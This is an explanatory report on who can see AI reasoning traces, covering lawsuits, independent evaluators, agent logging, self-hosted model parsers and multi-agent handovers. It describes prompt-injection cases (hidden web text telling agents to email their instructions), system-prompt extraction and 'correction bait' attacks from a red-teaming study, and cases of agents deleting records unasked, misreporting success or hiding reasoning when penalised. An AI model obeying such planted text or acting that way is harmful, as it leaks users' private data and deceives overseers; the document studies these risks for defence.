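Some of the best-known lawsuits against chatbot companies have relied on conversations, which the user could already see. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents found months of ChatGPT conversations on his phone and quoted them in a lawsuit against OpenAI that August. He had used GPT-4o, which doesn't write a reasoning trace before its answers, so his parents had no trace to ask for.

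Claimants who don't have the user's phone or password have a harder time finding out what the AI said. In December 2025, the estate of Suzanne Adams sued OpenAI over her death. Her son had killed her and then himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, some of which he had posted online. The estate complained that OpenAI had refused to provide the full conversations.

Courts can order much larger disclosures. In a copyright case brought by the New York Times and others, a judge ordered OpenAI in November 2025 to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. A second judge upheld the order in January 2026. The conversations dated from December 2022 to November 2024, mostly before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, so nearly all of them came from models that wrote no reasoning trace.

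We can therefore infer little from these disclosures about whether a court would make a company produce a model's reasoning. But the copyright order shows that a court can require a company to hand over sensitive records under restrictions. A judge could treat a reasoning trace the same way and let only the lawyers and their experts read it.

A trace would be important evidence in the ibuprofen case, where the model's reasoning included the risk to the kidneys but its answer did not. A claimant could argue that the product had identified the danger and failed to warn the user. The company might reply that a trace does not reliably show why a model gave an answer, but that would be a weak defence here, because the claimant needs to show only that the warning was in the trace and missing from the answer, not why it was left out.

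A new EU Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, will make this kind of evidence easier to obtain. It treats software as a product and lets a court order a company to disclose relevant evidence if the claimant has a plausible case. If the company doesn't comply, the court can presume that the product was defective. The directive covers injuries, including medically recognised psychological harm, but only for products that reach the market after that date. It won't help the woman who wanted a car loan, because a refused loan isn't an injury or damage to property.

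Neither a court order nor the directive can bring back a trace that nobody kept.

### Who can look on the public's behalf

Most people harmed by an AI will never sue, and few could interpret a reasoning trace if they won access to it. Independent experts with enough access could interpret traces for them.

METR has had more access than most. It read the reasoning of OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also gave it access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning traces, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

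In October, Anthropic went further and gave METR what it calls employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment, workspace in Anthropic's offices and use of its internal tools. Their access presumably includes traces, since METR had already read them in the spring.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants the public to be able to hold it to account but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Independent evaluators can see this material and publish their conclusions. Anthropic says they shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially.

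This resembles the Court of Justice's solution for trade secrets, except that Anthropic has more control over what the public learns. Anthropic can redact non-public information from METR's reports, whereas in the EU an authority or a judge decides how much a company must disclose.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. Readers know that important evidence is missing, but they can't check METR's reasoning against it.

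The redactions didn't prevent METR from disagreeing with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

In November, OpenAI announced similar arrangements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Its four assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Each assessor has its own agreed scope, so one may be able to read traces that another can't.

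None of this gives an individual anyone to complain to. METR's recent work at Anthropic concerns catastrophic risk and how quickly AI is speeding up AI research. METR might notice that a model often hides its reasons, and that finding would help loan applicants in general, but METR won't investigate why a bank refused one woman a car loan.

Public authorities are better suited to that. Data protection authorities already take individual complaints. The AI Omnibus also gives the EU's AI Office strong powers over certain systems, mainly those whose provider also makes the underlying model. These should include ChatGPT. After a complaint, the AI Office can order a company to explain its system, give access to it and keep relevant data. It can also appoint outside experts, who could help interpret a trace. If a bank builds its own system on another company's model, national authorities would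 usually be responsible for it.

*Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025), an essay from the Social Science Research Council, a US nonprofit, argues for giving more people access to traces. Users and businesses bear the consequences when a model is wrong, but they usually see only a summary, and outsiders have few ways to check whether it matches the trace. The essay proposes full traces for businesses that use AI in critical work, enough data for safety researchers to test whether traces predict bad behaviour, and decision processes that regulators can audit. It doesn't ask every company to follow DeepSeek in publishing everything.

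The essay appeared in June 2025 and still described Anthropic as showing its full reasoning. Anthropic's switch to summaries makes the essay's complaint stronger.

The essay argues more convincingly for showing traces to auditors and regulators than for showing them to users. It suggests that users could catch mistakes by inspecting a trace, but traces did little to help people do this in the experiments on consumer chat. An auditor can compare many traces, test whether they are faithful and rerun decisions with one detail changed. The woman refused a loan needs a short explanation that she can challenge, and the authority handling her complaint needs the trace.

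## What should a company see and keep when it uses AI agents?

The bank in the loan example had to answer for a rented model's decision without being able to read its reasoning. A company that uses an AI agent to work on its files, payments or customer records is in a similar position. Its users are mostly employees it can identify by their logins, so strangers are less of a risk than they are for a consumer app. But an agent can act on a wrong conclusion before anyone has read it, so mistakes may do more harm.

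With the main closed models, the provider can read the full trace and the company gets a summary at most, so neither has everything it needs to investigate a mistake. The provider's monitor might catch an agent planning sabotage, but the provider can't know that two customers with the same name are different people. The company knows they are, but can't read the full reasoning that led the agent to confuse them.

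### What developers lost when Google hid Gemini's reasoning

In May 2025, Google switched to summaries, and developers who had been using raw traces every day lost access to them. The opening post of *Massive Regression* called the change "a fundamental downgrade" and got 107 likes.

One person in the thread read how the model had broken down a request, looked for a misunderstanding and reworded the prompt. The same person used traces to decide which old reasoning to clear out of a long conversation, since abandoned attempts could still distract the model. Someone else used them to check that every response followed their custom instructions. Another liked finding flaws in their work in the trace that the model had politely left out of its answer. Someone also complained that customers could no longer check the token count they were paying for. A developer quoted by VentureBeat said that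 traces had "helped enormously in tuning agentic workflows".

In its first reply, Google told developers that AI Studio would now show summaries and asked what they used the raw thoughts for. One person objected to a company taking something away and then soliciting "pleading and groveling".

Logan Kilpatrick, whom VentureBeat describes as a senior product manager at Google DeepMind, gave the fuller reply. He called the summary "purely cosmetic", meaning that the model still reasons in full and Google writes the summary afterwards. That answered the people who thought Gemini's answers had got worse, but not the main complaint, that developers could no longer read the reasoning. His better argument was that the developer interface had returned no reasoning at all for months. Summaries gave software using that interface something to collect automatically, which was a real gain for a company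 running thousands of agent tasks.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, doubted that the raw reasoning text was worth much. He told VentureBeat that most users can't make sense of it, and that DeepSeek's R1 had written 30 pages of "pseudo-English" to solve a simple planning problem. But a developer can use the trace for debugging without believing it. If it suggests that the model misread an instruction, the developer can reword the instruction and run the task again to see whether the result improves.

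### What a company can record without the trace

A company can record what an agent does even if it never sees the agent's reasoning. To delete a file, for example, the agent has to write a tool call, which is a request for software to do something, and the company usually runs that software.

| What the company records | Failures it can reveal | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| The request and the system prompt | The employee asked for the wrong thing, or two instructions conflicted | Which instruction the model followed, and why |
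| Tool calls and their results | The agent changed the wrong file, or carried on after a warning | Whether the model noticed the warning |
| Approvals | Nobody checked a risky action, or somebody approved it | Whether that person understood what they were approving |
| The agent's answers | The agent reported success after an action had failed | Whether the model misread the result or misreported it |
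| Token counts | The model reasoned for far longer than usual, or hardly at all | What the reasoning contained |
| Reasoning summaries | The model misunderstood the task, if the summary mentions it | Whatever the summary leaves out |

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can send most of this to a company's own logging system. According to Anthropic's monitoring guide, one identifier links everything the agent does in response to a single prompt. Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, has a similar log, which shows whether the user approved each action, rejected it or had already given the agent permission.

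When a company switches on Claude Code's logging, the log shows by default which tool the agent used, how long it took and whether it succeeded, but not the prompts, the responses or the details of each tool call. An administrator can add these, but the log of tool results still cuts off any input value longer than 512 characters, so it could be missing the part of a long database command that caused damage.

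None of these options adds the reasoning to the logs. LangWatch, whose software collects such logs, notes that Claude Code removes it even when exporting full requests and responses.

Token counts can partly make up for not seeing a model's full reasoning. According to *Extended thinking*, Anthropic's developer interface reports how many of the billed tokens were reasoning. Suppose an agent normally uses about 800 reasoning tokens to process a refund, and one refund takes 40,000. The company can't tell from the count what the model was doing, but it has good reason to check that refund before paying it.

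Administrators should also make sure that nobody can quietly turn the log off. A settings file inside a software project can disable Claude Code's event log unless the company's central settings prevent this. Many people, and possibly the agent itself, may be able to edit that file.

### Trying to diagnose Claude Code from outside

In early 2026, Claude Code's customers found it hard to investigate a problem without the agent's reasoning. Many thought the agent had got worse. Fortune (2026) reported that some had cancelled their subscriptions, and that a senior AI executive at AMD, the chipmaker, had called Claude Code "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

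One user analysed stored sessions and concluded that the depth of Claude's thinking had fallen by about 67% by late February. Boris Cherny, who works on Claude Code, replied on the programmers' forum Hacker News that the analysis was probably misleading. Claude Code had stopped displaying reasoning by default because most people didn't look at it, and this also kept the reasoning out of the transcripts on users' computers. The model was still reasoning. But Cherny also described two changes that could have reduced how much it reasoned, so the user may have been partly right. Nobody could reliably tell from the transcripts alone whether Claude had skipped the missing reasoning or Anthropic had hidden it.

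Later in April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes the company had made. It had lowered the default amount of reasoning, told the model to write less, and introduced a bug that affected the agent's memory.

The bug came from an attempt to save money. When someone returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, but it kept clearing it at every turn. The agent continued working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users noticed that it forgot things, repeated itself and chose odd tools. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. An unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning had stopped the bug from appearing in most command-line sessions, which made it harder to reproduce.

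Reading the trace might not have helped customers much, because the problem was what Claude Code removed afterwards. Token counts might have been more useful, since the bug also stopped Claude Code from reusing text the server had already processed and stored. Reusing that text costs less than processing it again. Claude Code's log counts reused tokens separately, so a company that tracked them could have seen that sessions became unusually expensive after a long break.

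Several developers who replied to Cherny still wanted the reasoning back. One used it to stop Claude when it was heading in the wrong direction. Another had written software that interrupted the agent whenever its reasoning contained the word "pragmatic", because in that developer's experience the pragmatic fix was always wrong. A third had often seen Claude write confused reasoning and then do the right thing. An alarm based on the text would therefore interrupt some good work, though that may be acceptable when the agent can delete things.

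In June, Patrick McCanna looked for the reasoning in his own Claude Code logs and found a 600-character encrypted signature but no text. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic* (2026), he warned readers to learn this "before you promise anyone an audit trail". He also pointed out that the reasoning Claude Code can display on screen is a summary. His title overstates the problem, since a summary isn't a forgery, but his warning was sound. A company that had promised its customers or auditors a record of an agent's reasoning could not have produced one.

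McCanna wrote that customers could get the full text through an enterprise agreement. Anthropic's current developer guide mentions no such arrangement, so a company that needs the text should ask before signing a contract.

In a Hacker News thread about the post, started by 0o_MrPatrick_o0, one commenter refused to use any model with hidden reasoning. They feared that an attacker could plant instructions in the reasoning to make the agent send out private data, and that the summary would hide what had happened. The August research on encrypted blocks showed that planted instructions are a real risk. But the agent would normally still need a tool to send the data, so a company that records tool calls could see the transfer, though it might never learn why the agent made it.

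### Status notes for people watching an agent

A long task can leave an employee looking at a blank screen for several minutes, so providers have added short messages about what the agent is doing, which Anthropic calls progress updates. On recent models such as Claude Fable 5.2, the agent can write one before a tool call to explain what it has just found and what it will do next. In Anthropic's example, the agent has discovered that a program never renews an expired login token and is about to edit the file responsible.

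Anthropic describes these notes as "written for the person watching the agent". The model reasons elsewhere and chooses what to tell the reader. But the notes look like reasoning, and one of Anthropic's settings returns them in the same form as reasoning summaries, with nothing to tell them apart. The company usually receives a summary of the note in a sentence or two, which is even further from the original reasoning.

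OpenAI has a similar feature for some of its models. It recommends that developers label intermediate messages "commentary" and the finished answer "final_answer". If software loses the labels, it can treat an intermediate message, such as a promise to inspect the logs, as the finished answer.

The notes are most useful when someone checks them against the agent's actions. If an agent writes that it will compare two accounts and its next tool call deletes one, the company's software can pause the task without access to the trace. This check won't catch an agent that announces a bad decision and then carries it out, but a person watching might.

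Companies can't count on a note before every action, because the model can skip any of them. Anthropic's models write fewer notes when they work at high effort or use many tools in a row, and those are likely to be the tasks where a person most needs to know what the model is doing.

Forcing the notes to be very short may also make the agent perform worse. One of the three changes that Anthropic reversed in April was an instruction to write less, which limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final responses to 100. In one of Anthropic's later tests, the instruction reduced performance by 3%. Anthropic didn't publish separate results for the two limits, so the shorter notes may not have caused the drop.

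### How long to keep the records

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically. Article 26 will require companies that use these systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as credit and hiring. They would probably cover an agent that screens job applicants but not one that tidies up customer records.

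Neither article mentions a model's reasoning, and a company does not control a reasoning trace it never receives. The company could therefore comply with both articles and still be unable to find out why an agent rejected an applicant.

Under a zero-retention contract, the provider agrees not to store a company's data. This protects confidential material, but the company may have only its own logs to rely on after an accident.

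Other customers may be able to get records from the provider. Anthropic's Compliance API lets a business download employees' conversations and agent sessions for audits and legal disputes. According to Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ*, the session transcripts contain prompts, responses and tool calls but no reasoning, not even a summary. They have several other gaps:

- If a company builds its own agent and connects it to Claude with an API key, it can't get any message text this way.
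- Sessions under a zero-retention contract are missing.
- Claude Code sessions that run through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud are missing too.
- Long tool inputs and results are cut off at 10,000 bytes unless the company asks for more.

Anthropic also keeps an activity feed for six years, much longer than the AI Act's minimum. The feed shows who started a chat, uploaded a file or changed a setting, but includes none of the text. Recording starts only when a customer turns the feed on, so a customer that does this after an accident will find no record of the accident.

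Employees can also delete evidence, deliberately or not. Anthropic keeps a business's chats indefinitely by default. But if an employee deletes a chat, its messages and files are deleted too, according to Anthropic's *Retrieve and delete chats, files, and projects*. A company that may need these records later has to export copies regularly.

Keeping everything would be a mistake, because a detailed log ends up containing secrets. Coralogix, another company that handles these logs, says Claude Code's content settings are off by default partly to limit the exposure of sensitive text. The setting that exports full requests is the riskiest because each request repeats the whole conversation, so a password someone pastes in early can appear in the log dozens of times.

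It makes sense to keep two logs. The first is a basic record of actions, times and approvals, which the company can keep for years because it contains little that a thief could use. The second holds prompts, tool results and reasoning blocks. Few people should be able to open it, and the company should remove passwords from the readable text before saving it. Six months would be a reasonable starting point for keeping the second log, but the right period depends on how long a mistake is likely to go unnoticed. A customer may spot a missing order within a week but a wrong tax record only at the end of the year. Data protection law also limits how long a company can keep personal information it no longer needs.

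### One deleted customer record

Suppose an employee at a furniture shop asks an agent to remove duplicate customer accounts. The agent finds two accounts for Eva Lindqvist at the same address, deletes the newer one and reports that it has removed a duplicate. But the accounts belong to a mother and daughter who have the same name and live together. Two weeks later, the daughter calls because her orders have disappeared.

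The dates of birth on the two accounts were 29 years apart. In its trace, the model noticed this and guessed that one date was a typing error. It considered asking the employee but decided not to, because the shop had instructed it in the system prompt to avoid unnecessary questions.

The table shows what an investigator could find out from three sets of records.

| Question | Basic event log | Content log with summaries | Content log with the full trace |
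|---|---|---|---|
| Who started the task, and when? | The employee, at 10:14 | The same | The same |
| Did anyone approve the deletion? | No, the agent already had permission | The same | The same |
| Which account did the agent delete? | Unknown, unless the database keeps its own log | Number 7093 | Number 7093 |
| What information did the agent have? | Unknown | Two accounts with the same name and address but different dates of birth | The same |
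| Did the model notice the dates? | Unknown | Unknown, because the summary mentions only the matching details | Yes, and it guessed that one was wrong |
| Why didn't it ask? | Unknown | The system prompt is a possible reason | It referred to the instruction about unnecessary questions |

With only the basic log, the shop might not know which account to restore. It would still learn that the agent could delete customer accounts without asking anyone, which is probably the most important thing to fix.

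The content log adds the most. The shop could see that the agent had both dates of birth and deleted the account anyway. It could then block any deletion where the dates don't match. This rule would work whether the model had missed the difference or dismissed it. If there were no backup, the search result in the log might also contain enough to rebuild the account.

The full trace points to a different cause, the shop's own instruction. Without the trace, the shop might fix the deletion rule but leave the instruction in place, and the agent might then merge two accounts or cancel an order when it should ask first.

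The trace still might not give the real reason. As with the refused loan, the shop could test this by rerunning the task on a copy of the database many times, with and without the instruction. One run of each wouldn't be enough because responses vary randomly, and developers can't reduce that randomness in Anthropic's newest models.

An investigator who had only the content log could run the same test, but would first have to suspect the instruction. Either way, the shop would need to have kept the system prompt, the model's exact version and the descriptions of its tools. Anthropic's session transcripts leave out the tool descriptions, so the shop would have to save those itself.

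A company that uses a closed model needs the provider's help to get the reasoning trace, and the provider might refuse. If its agents can do serious damage, the company should therefore try to get the provider to agree in advance to preserve the trace after an incident and let the company or an independent investigator read it.

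## What changes when an organisation runs the model itself?

An organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can read, store or delete everything the model writes, including its reasoning trace. The organisation, rather than the model's provider, decides who sees the trace and must keep it from people who shouldn't see it.

Organisations of very different sizes can run a model themselves. The smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models needs only 16 GB of memory, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), so it can run on a good laptop. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the makers of a popular program for running models, recommends eight of Nvidia's B300 chips for it. When Moonshot released the weights in July, Kimi K3 ranked third on one independent index, behind only Claude Fable 5 and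 GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Moonshot has since released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is the largest open model in the world, according to People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026).

### Who the organisation is hiding the trace from

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it themselves, so its reasoning can't be hidden from them. They can read every reasoning trace and train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't revoke access to gpt-oss now that the weights are public. Hiding traces on a public website therefore does nothing to prevent distillation, because anyone who wants to copy the model can generate as many traces as they like. It can help only if the organisation has trained its own version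 of the model and kept those weights private.

But the traces an attacker generates on their own copy of the model concern only the attacker's own prompts. The downloaded files don't include the organisation's system prompt, customer records or past conversations. Someone who can reach only the organisation's public service has to extract this material through it, and the trace is one place it may appear.

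An attacker can practise on their own copy of a model until they find a question that makes it write out confidential data, then ask that question of a public service that runs the same model. A deployer should therefore assume that attackers know how its model reasons, and protect the data it gives the model.

### From the model to the screen

OpenAI and DeepSeek illustrate their formats by asking a model what 2 + 2 is. In OpenAI's example, gpt-oss writes in its analysis channel that this is simple arithmetic, then writes the answer in its final channel. In DeepSeek's example, the model writes "Simple arithmetic" and then a tag that closes the reasoning. The output has no opening tag because DeepSeek's software has already put one at the end of the prompt.

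After the parser splits the text at the markers, the server sends the reasoning and the answer in separate fields to the program that made the request. That program, usually the organisation's website or app, controls what users see.

The parser has to match the model, because developers mark reasoning in different ways. The table draws on guides from OpenAI, DeepSeek and vLLM, and on NVIDIA's *Reasoning Parsing*.

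| Model | How it marks the trace | What can confuse a parser |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | A channel label on each message | A reply can contain several reasoning messages, with tool calls among them |
| DeepSeek V4 | An opening and a closing tag | The opening tag is in the prompt, so the output may contain only the closing one |
| Qwen3.5 | An opening and a closing tag | NVIDIA's parser needs to see the opening tag |
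| Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 | An opening and a closing tag | The parser has to treat the text as reasoning from the first token |
| Kimi K3 | A "think" channel, with three tokens in each marker | The opening marker may be in the prompt |

One version of DeepSeek V4 Pro also comes without a chat template, the file that normally turns a conversation into the format a model expects. According to vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, deployers can apply the right format by using DeepSeek's own code or turning on a setting.

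### Where a wrong setting exposes the trace

If nobody sets a parser, the answer field contains both the reasoning and the answer, so an app that displays that field will show both.

The same thing can happen even when a parser is set. In February 2026, a developer running the Chinese model GLM-4.7-Flash had set vLLM's parser for GLM models, but the reasoning appeared in the answer field and the reasoning field was empty. Their report, *Reasoning content is output in 'content' when serving with vLLM*, includes an answer that begins by analysing the user's request. A reply in a vLLM forum thread about a similar model, *GLM 4.7-FP8 Reasoning Start Issues?*, offers a likely explanation. If the model leaves out the opening tag, the parser may find no reasoning to separate.

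A setting that works in simple tests can also fail later. Thump604 reported in *Reasoning content leaks into content field when tool calls are present (Nemotron)* that an Nvidia model's reasoning leaked into its answers when it called a tool.

These two developers were asking harmless questions, about vLLM and the weather in Paris. Their reports show how a reasoning trace can leak, but they aren't evidence that anyone's private data did. But on a hospital website, the same fault could expose the model's reasoning to a patient.

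In both cases, the software failed to separate the reasoning from the answer and treated it as part of the answer. An app can guard against this by holding back any reply that contains reasoning markers. If the model always reasons, the app should also hold back any reply with an empty reasoning field, since the empty field was the sign of the failure in the GLM case.

Even a parser that works perfectly only separates the reasoning from the answer. According to vLLM's *Reasoning Outputs*, the server returns the reasoning in a field next to the answer. If a web page calls the server directly, the reasoning reaches the user's computer even if the page never displays it, and anyone who knows how to inspect web traffic can read it. To keep the reasoning hidden, the organisation needs its own program between the model and the public to remove it.

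A program that hides the reasoning has to remove the right fields. vLLM renamed its reasoning field from "reasoning_content" to "reasoning", so a filter that looks for the old name could stop working after an upgrade. Many organisations also use a gateway, which gives different models a common interface. LiteLLM's *'Thinking' / 'Reasoning Content'*, a guide to one such gateway, includes an example message from a Claude model in which the same reasoning appears in three places. Passing on only the answer field is safer than listing every field to remove.

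Turning the model's reasoning off isn't a reliable safeguard. In both vLLM's and NVIDIA's software, a request's settings override the server's defaults, so a user who can send their own settings can turn reasoning back on. NVIDIA also warns that Kimi K2.7 may keep reasoning after a request to stop. An organisation that hadn't set up a parser because it had turned reasoning off would then show the trace to everyone.

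### What OpenAI tells people who run gpt-oss

OpenAI advises against showing gpt-oss's raw trace to end users, but it intends the trace for analysis and safety research, and the model needs it to use tools. For example, if a user asks about the weather in San Francisco, the model writes in its trace that it needs the weather function, then calls it. The deployer's software should return that reasoning to the model along with the function's result. Once the model has given its final answer, the software should drop the reasoning from the conversation.

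OpenAI recommends showing users a summary written by a second model that also blocks harmful content, as in ChatGPT. Its format for gpt-oss can include both the summary and the raw reasoning in one response. This is useful for researchers, but a careless developer could forward both to users. Another format that OpenAI describes includes the raw reasoning unless the request excludes it.

The trace needs this filtering partly because OpenAI chose not to train it to look safe. The company had found that penalising bad thoughts could teach a model to hide them, and it wanted deployers to be able to build their own monitors. As a result, the trace may contain made-up information and language that breaks OpenAI's safety policies. Korbak and Carroll, two OpenAI researchers, described the same policy for the company's frontier models in March 2026, though OpenAI later found that its graders had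 seen some traces by accident.

This is a sensible trade for a deployer that runs a monitor, but one that only displays the raw trace gets the unfiltered text without the safety benefit. Deployers of other open models should find out whether the developer made the same choice. If they train the model further, they also have to keep its traces hidden from whatever grades its work.

Hiding the trace won't fully protect the deployer's instructions. In OpenAI's tests, gpt-oss-120b resisted users' attempts to extract its system prompt about 83% of the time and gpt-oss-20b about 88%, compared with 99% for o4-mini, which OpenAI hosted. OpenAI warns that system prompts may also be less effective at preventing jailbreaks in the gpt-oss models than in o4-mini.

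### A hospital portal that leaks

*Leaky Thoughts* found that models repeat a user's private details in their reasoning traces. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (Otroshi Shahreza, 2026) tested whether models also reveal other people's details. The study focuses on Apertus, an open Swiss model. Governments and public bodies often want a "sovereign" model like this to keep control of their AI and data.

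In each test, the model works for an organisation such as a hospital, a tax office or a health insurer. Its system prompt contains the records of three invented people, with details such as social security numbers and diagnoses. One of these people is logged in, and a strict rule forbids the model from giving them anyone else's data in any form. The logged-in user knows another person's name and tries to learn more about that person, without special access or jailbreaks.

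The 630 requests were in six languages. Some simply asked for another person's number and diagnosis. Others asked the model to translate or summarise the records, or used what Otroshi Shahreza calls a correction bait, in which the user gives a wrong social security number and asks the model to correct it if necessary. Apertus 8B, without reasoning, replied to one of these that it couldn't confirm or correct the number, then gave the right one. Correction baits worked on it 96% of the time.

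The table shows results with reasoning switched on and covers only replies in which the model finished reasoning. Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| Model | Leaked in the answer | Leaked only in the trace | Leaked in either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 79% | 7% | 87% |
| Qwen3 8B | 42% | 22% | 65% |
| Qwen3 32B | 23% | 27% | 50% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think | 0% | 49% | 50% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0% | 16% | 16% |
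| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 3% | 3% |

Across all the models with a reasoning mode, the share of replies with protected information in the trace but not in the answer ranged from 3% to 49%. For Qwen3 8B, reasoning reduced the share of answers containing leaks from 55% to 42%, but 65% of replies had a leak in the answer, the trace or both.

How much hiding the trace helps depends on the model. It would have prevented nearly every leak from Olmo 3.1 32B Think but very few from Apertus 8B, because that model's answers were leaking anyway.

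Telling models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning didn't significantly reduce these hidden leaks for any of them. A smaller Olmo model even wrote out other people's data when the question had nothing to do with them. When users asked about the deadline for a form, this happened in 32% of replies.

Reasoning can also reveal private information through the answer, even when the trace is hidden. When users asked Qwen3 32B whether someone had a mental-health diagnosis on file, it refused to answer for 75% of people with a psychiatric diagnosis and 25% of those without one, because it checked the record before deciding whether to refuse. If one patient in ten had such a diagnosis, a refusal would raise the chance that a particular patient had one from 10% to 25%. A filter that searches answers for names and numbers would miss this leak.

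Keeping old reasoning in the prompt is another risk. In some tests, the other person's record had been removed from the prompt, but the model's earlier reasoning about it remained. Olmo 3 7B Think then repeated part of the record in 8 of 57 conversations, while most of the other models almost never did. OpenAI advises dropping reasoning after a final answer so that gpt-oss works properly, and doing so would also help prevent these leaks.

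The study involved no real patients, and its results don't predict how often a real hospital would leak patient information. It tested models without the access controls a hospital should have, and the largest had 70 billion parameters, far fewer than Kimi K3. The study also gave the models records the logged-in person had no right to see. A hospital could avoid most of these leaks by keeping those records out of the prompt.

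### What the deployer gains and loses

If the furniture shop from the previous section had run its own copy of the model, it would have had the agent's full trace in its log. It could also have rerun the task on exactly the same version, because the weights don't change unless the shop changes them.

Self-hosting also gives an organisation access to the model's internal computation, which customers of a hosted model don't have. Most organisations lack the expertise to study it themselves, but they could let an outside researcher look for reasoning that doesn't appear in the trace.

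An organisation that keeps full reasoning traces takes on new responsibilities. A bank that uses a hosted model can tell an applicant that it never received the trace, but a bank that runs its own model would need another reason to withhold it. A leak of its logs would also be more dangerous than a leak of the encrypted blocks that a hosted model's customer holds, because the traces in the logs are plain text unless the bank encrypts them.

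The biggest loss is the provider's safety work. OpenAI's model card warns that some companies will need extra safeguards to match the protections around its hosted models. A self-hosted model comes without the provider's monitors, summariser or filters, and nobody watches for suspicious patterns across thousands of customers. The organisation has to choose a model to write summaries, check that they don't repeat private data, and find people to review alerts from its own monitor. A small company that wouldn't do this work is probably safer with a hosted model, even though it would see less of the reasoning.

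### Settings for a staff tool and a public service

Suppose a hospital runs one open-weight model for two purposes. Its billing staff use an agent to correct invoices, and its patients ask questions through a website. These settings would suit the two systems:

| Setting | Billing agent | Patient website |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model server | Only through the billing software | Only through the website's own server, never from a patient's browser |
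| Records in the prompt | Those the employee may already open | Only the logged-in patient's |
| What the user sees | The answer and a list of actions, with the trace available to the technical team | The answer, with its assumptions and sources |
| Reasoning settings in a request | Staff can ask for more or less reasoning | The server ignores anything the patient's browser sends |
| Reasoning from earlier turns | Kept until the agent finishes a task, then removed from the conversation | The same |
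| Monitor | Reads the trace and planned actions, and can pause a change to an invoice | Reads the trace and answer, and can hold back a reply |
| Stored traces | A restricted log, for six months to begin with | A separate restricted log, for longer if a patient complains |

The billing staff are end users too, so OpenAI's advice about raw traces applies to them. The technical team needs the trace to find out why the agent changed the wrong invoice, but most employees would do better with the list of actions. If the agent can open records that an employee can't, even a summary of its reasoning could reveal what those records contain.

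I'd leave summaries off the patient website at first. They would do little to help patients check an answer, and the hospital would have another model to test for leaks. If the hospital adds summaries later, the summariser should run on its own server so that only the summary reaches the browser.

Before opening the website, the hospital should test it with invented patients. It could give one of them an unusual diagnosis, log in as another and ask the kinds of questions in Otroshi Shahreza's study. The testers should look for the diagnosis in everything the server sends to the browser, including fields the page doesn't display. The tests should include requests that use tools and replies that stop partway through. The testers could also deliberately put the wrong patient's record in the prompt to check that the monitor works.

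The hospital should repeat these tests whenever it changes the model or the serving software, which could be often. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) covered a new DeepSeek model in October, and Kimi K3.1 Pro followed in November. Kimi K3 marks its reasoning differently from K2.6, so a parser that worked for K2.6 could show K3's reasoning to a patient.

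## What reasoning should one AI agent pass to another?

When several AI agents share a job, the company that sets them up has to decide how much of each agent's reasoning to pass to the next.

Passing on more reasoning makes the next agent more likely to spot a bad guess, but it also passes on private data and any hostile text the earlier agent has read. For most handovers, a short report with fixed fields is the best compromise, and the full traces should go to a monitor.

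### One hotel enquiry, three handover rules

Suppose an office manager asks three agents to arrange a work trip. The planner divides up the job, the researcher reads web pages, and the writer can send email. The manager wants a hotel in Porto for four people from 12 to 14 May, at most €200 per room per night, and asks the agents to email the hotel for a quote. The manager adds that Marta has used a wheelchair since her operation in March, so the hotel must be step-free.

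The researcher finds a hotel that charges €165. Its website mentions a step-free entrance, and the researcher guesses that the bedrooms are step-free too. The researcher also reads a travel site with hidden text that tells AI agents to email their full instructions to a "rate-checking" address.

The table shows what agents could pass on at each step if the company requires the full trace, a short structured report or only the final result.

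| Step | Full trace | Short structured report | Final result only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner to researcher | Marta's name and operation, plus the trip details | City, dates, number of rooms, price limit and the need for step-free access | The same trip details, in a sentence or two |
| Researcher to writer | All of that, plus the hidden instruction and the guess about bedrooms | Hotel, price, email address and sources, with bedroom access marked "not confirmed" | Hotel, price and email address, with the hotel described as step-free |
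| Writer to hotel | An email that might mention the operation or the €200 limit, and perhaps a second email to the attacker | An email that asks about the bedrooms | An email that asks only for a quote |

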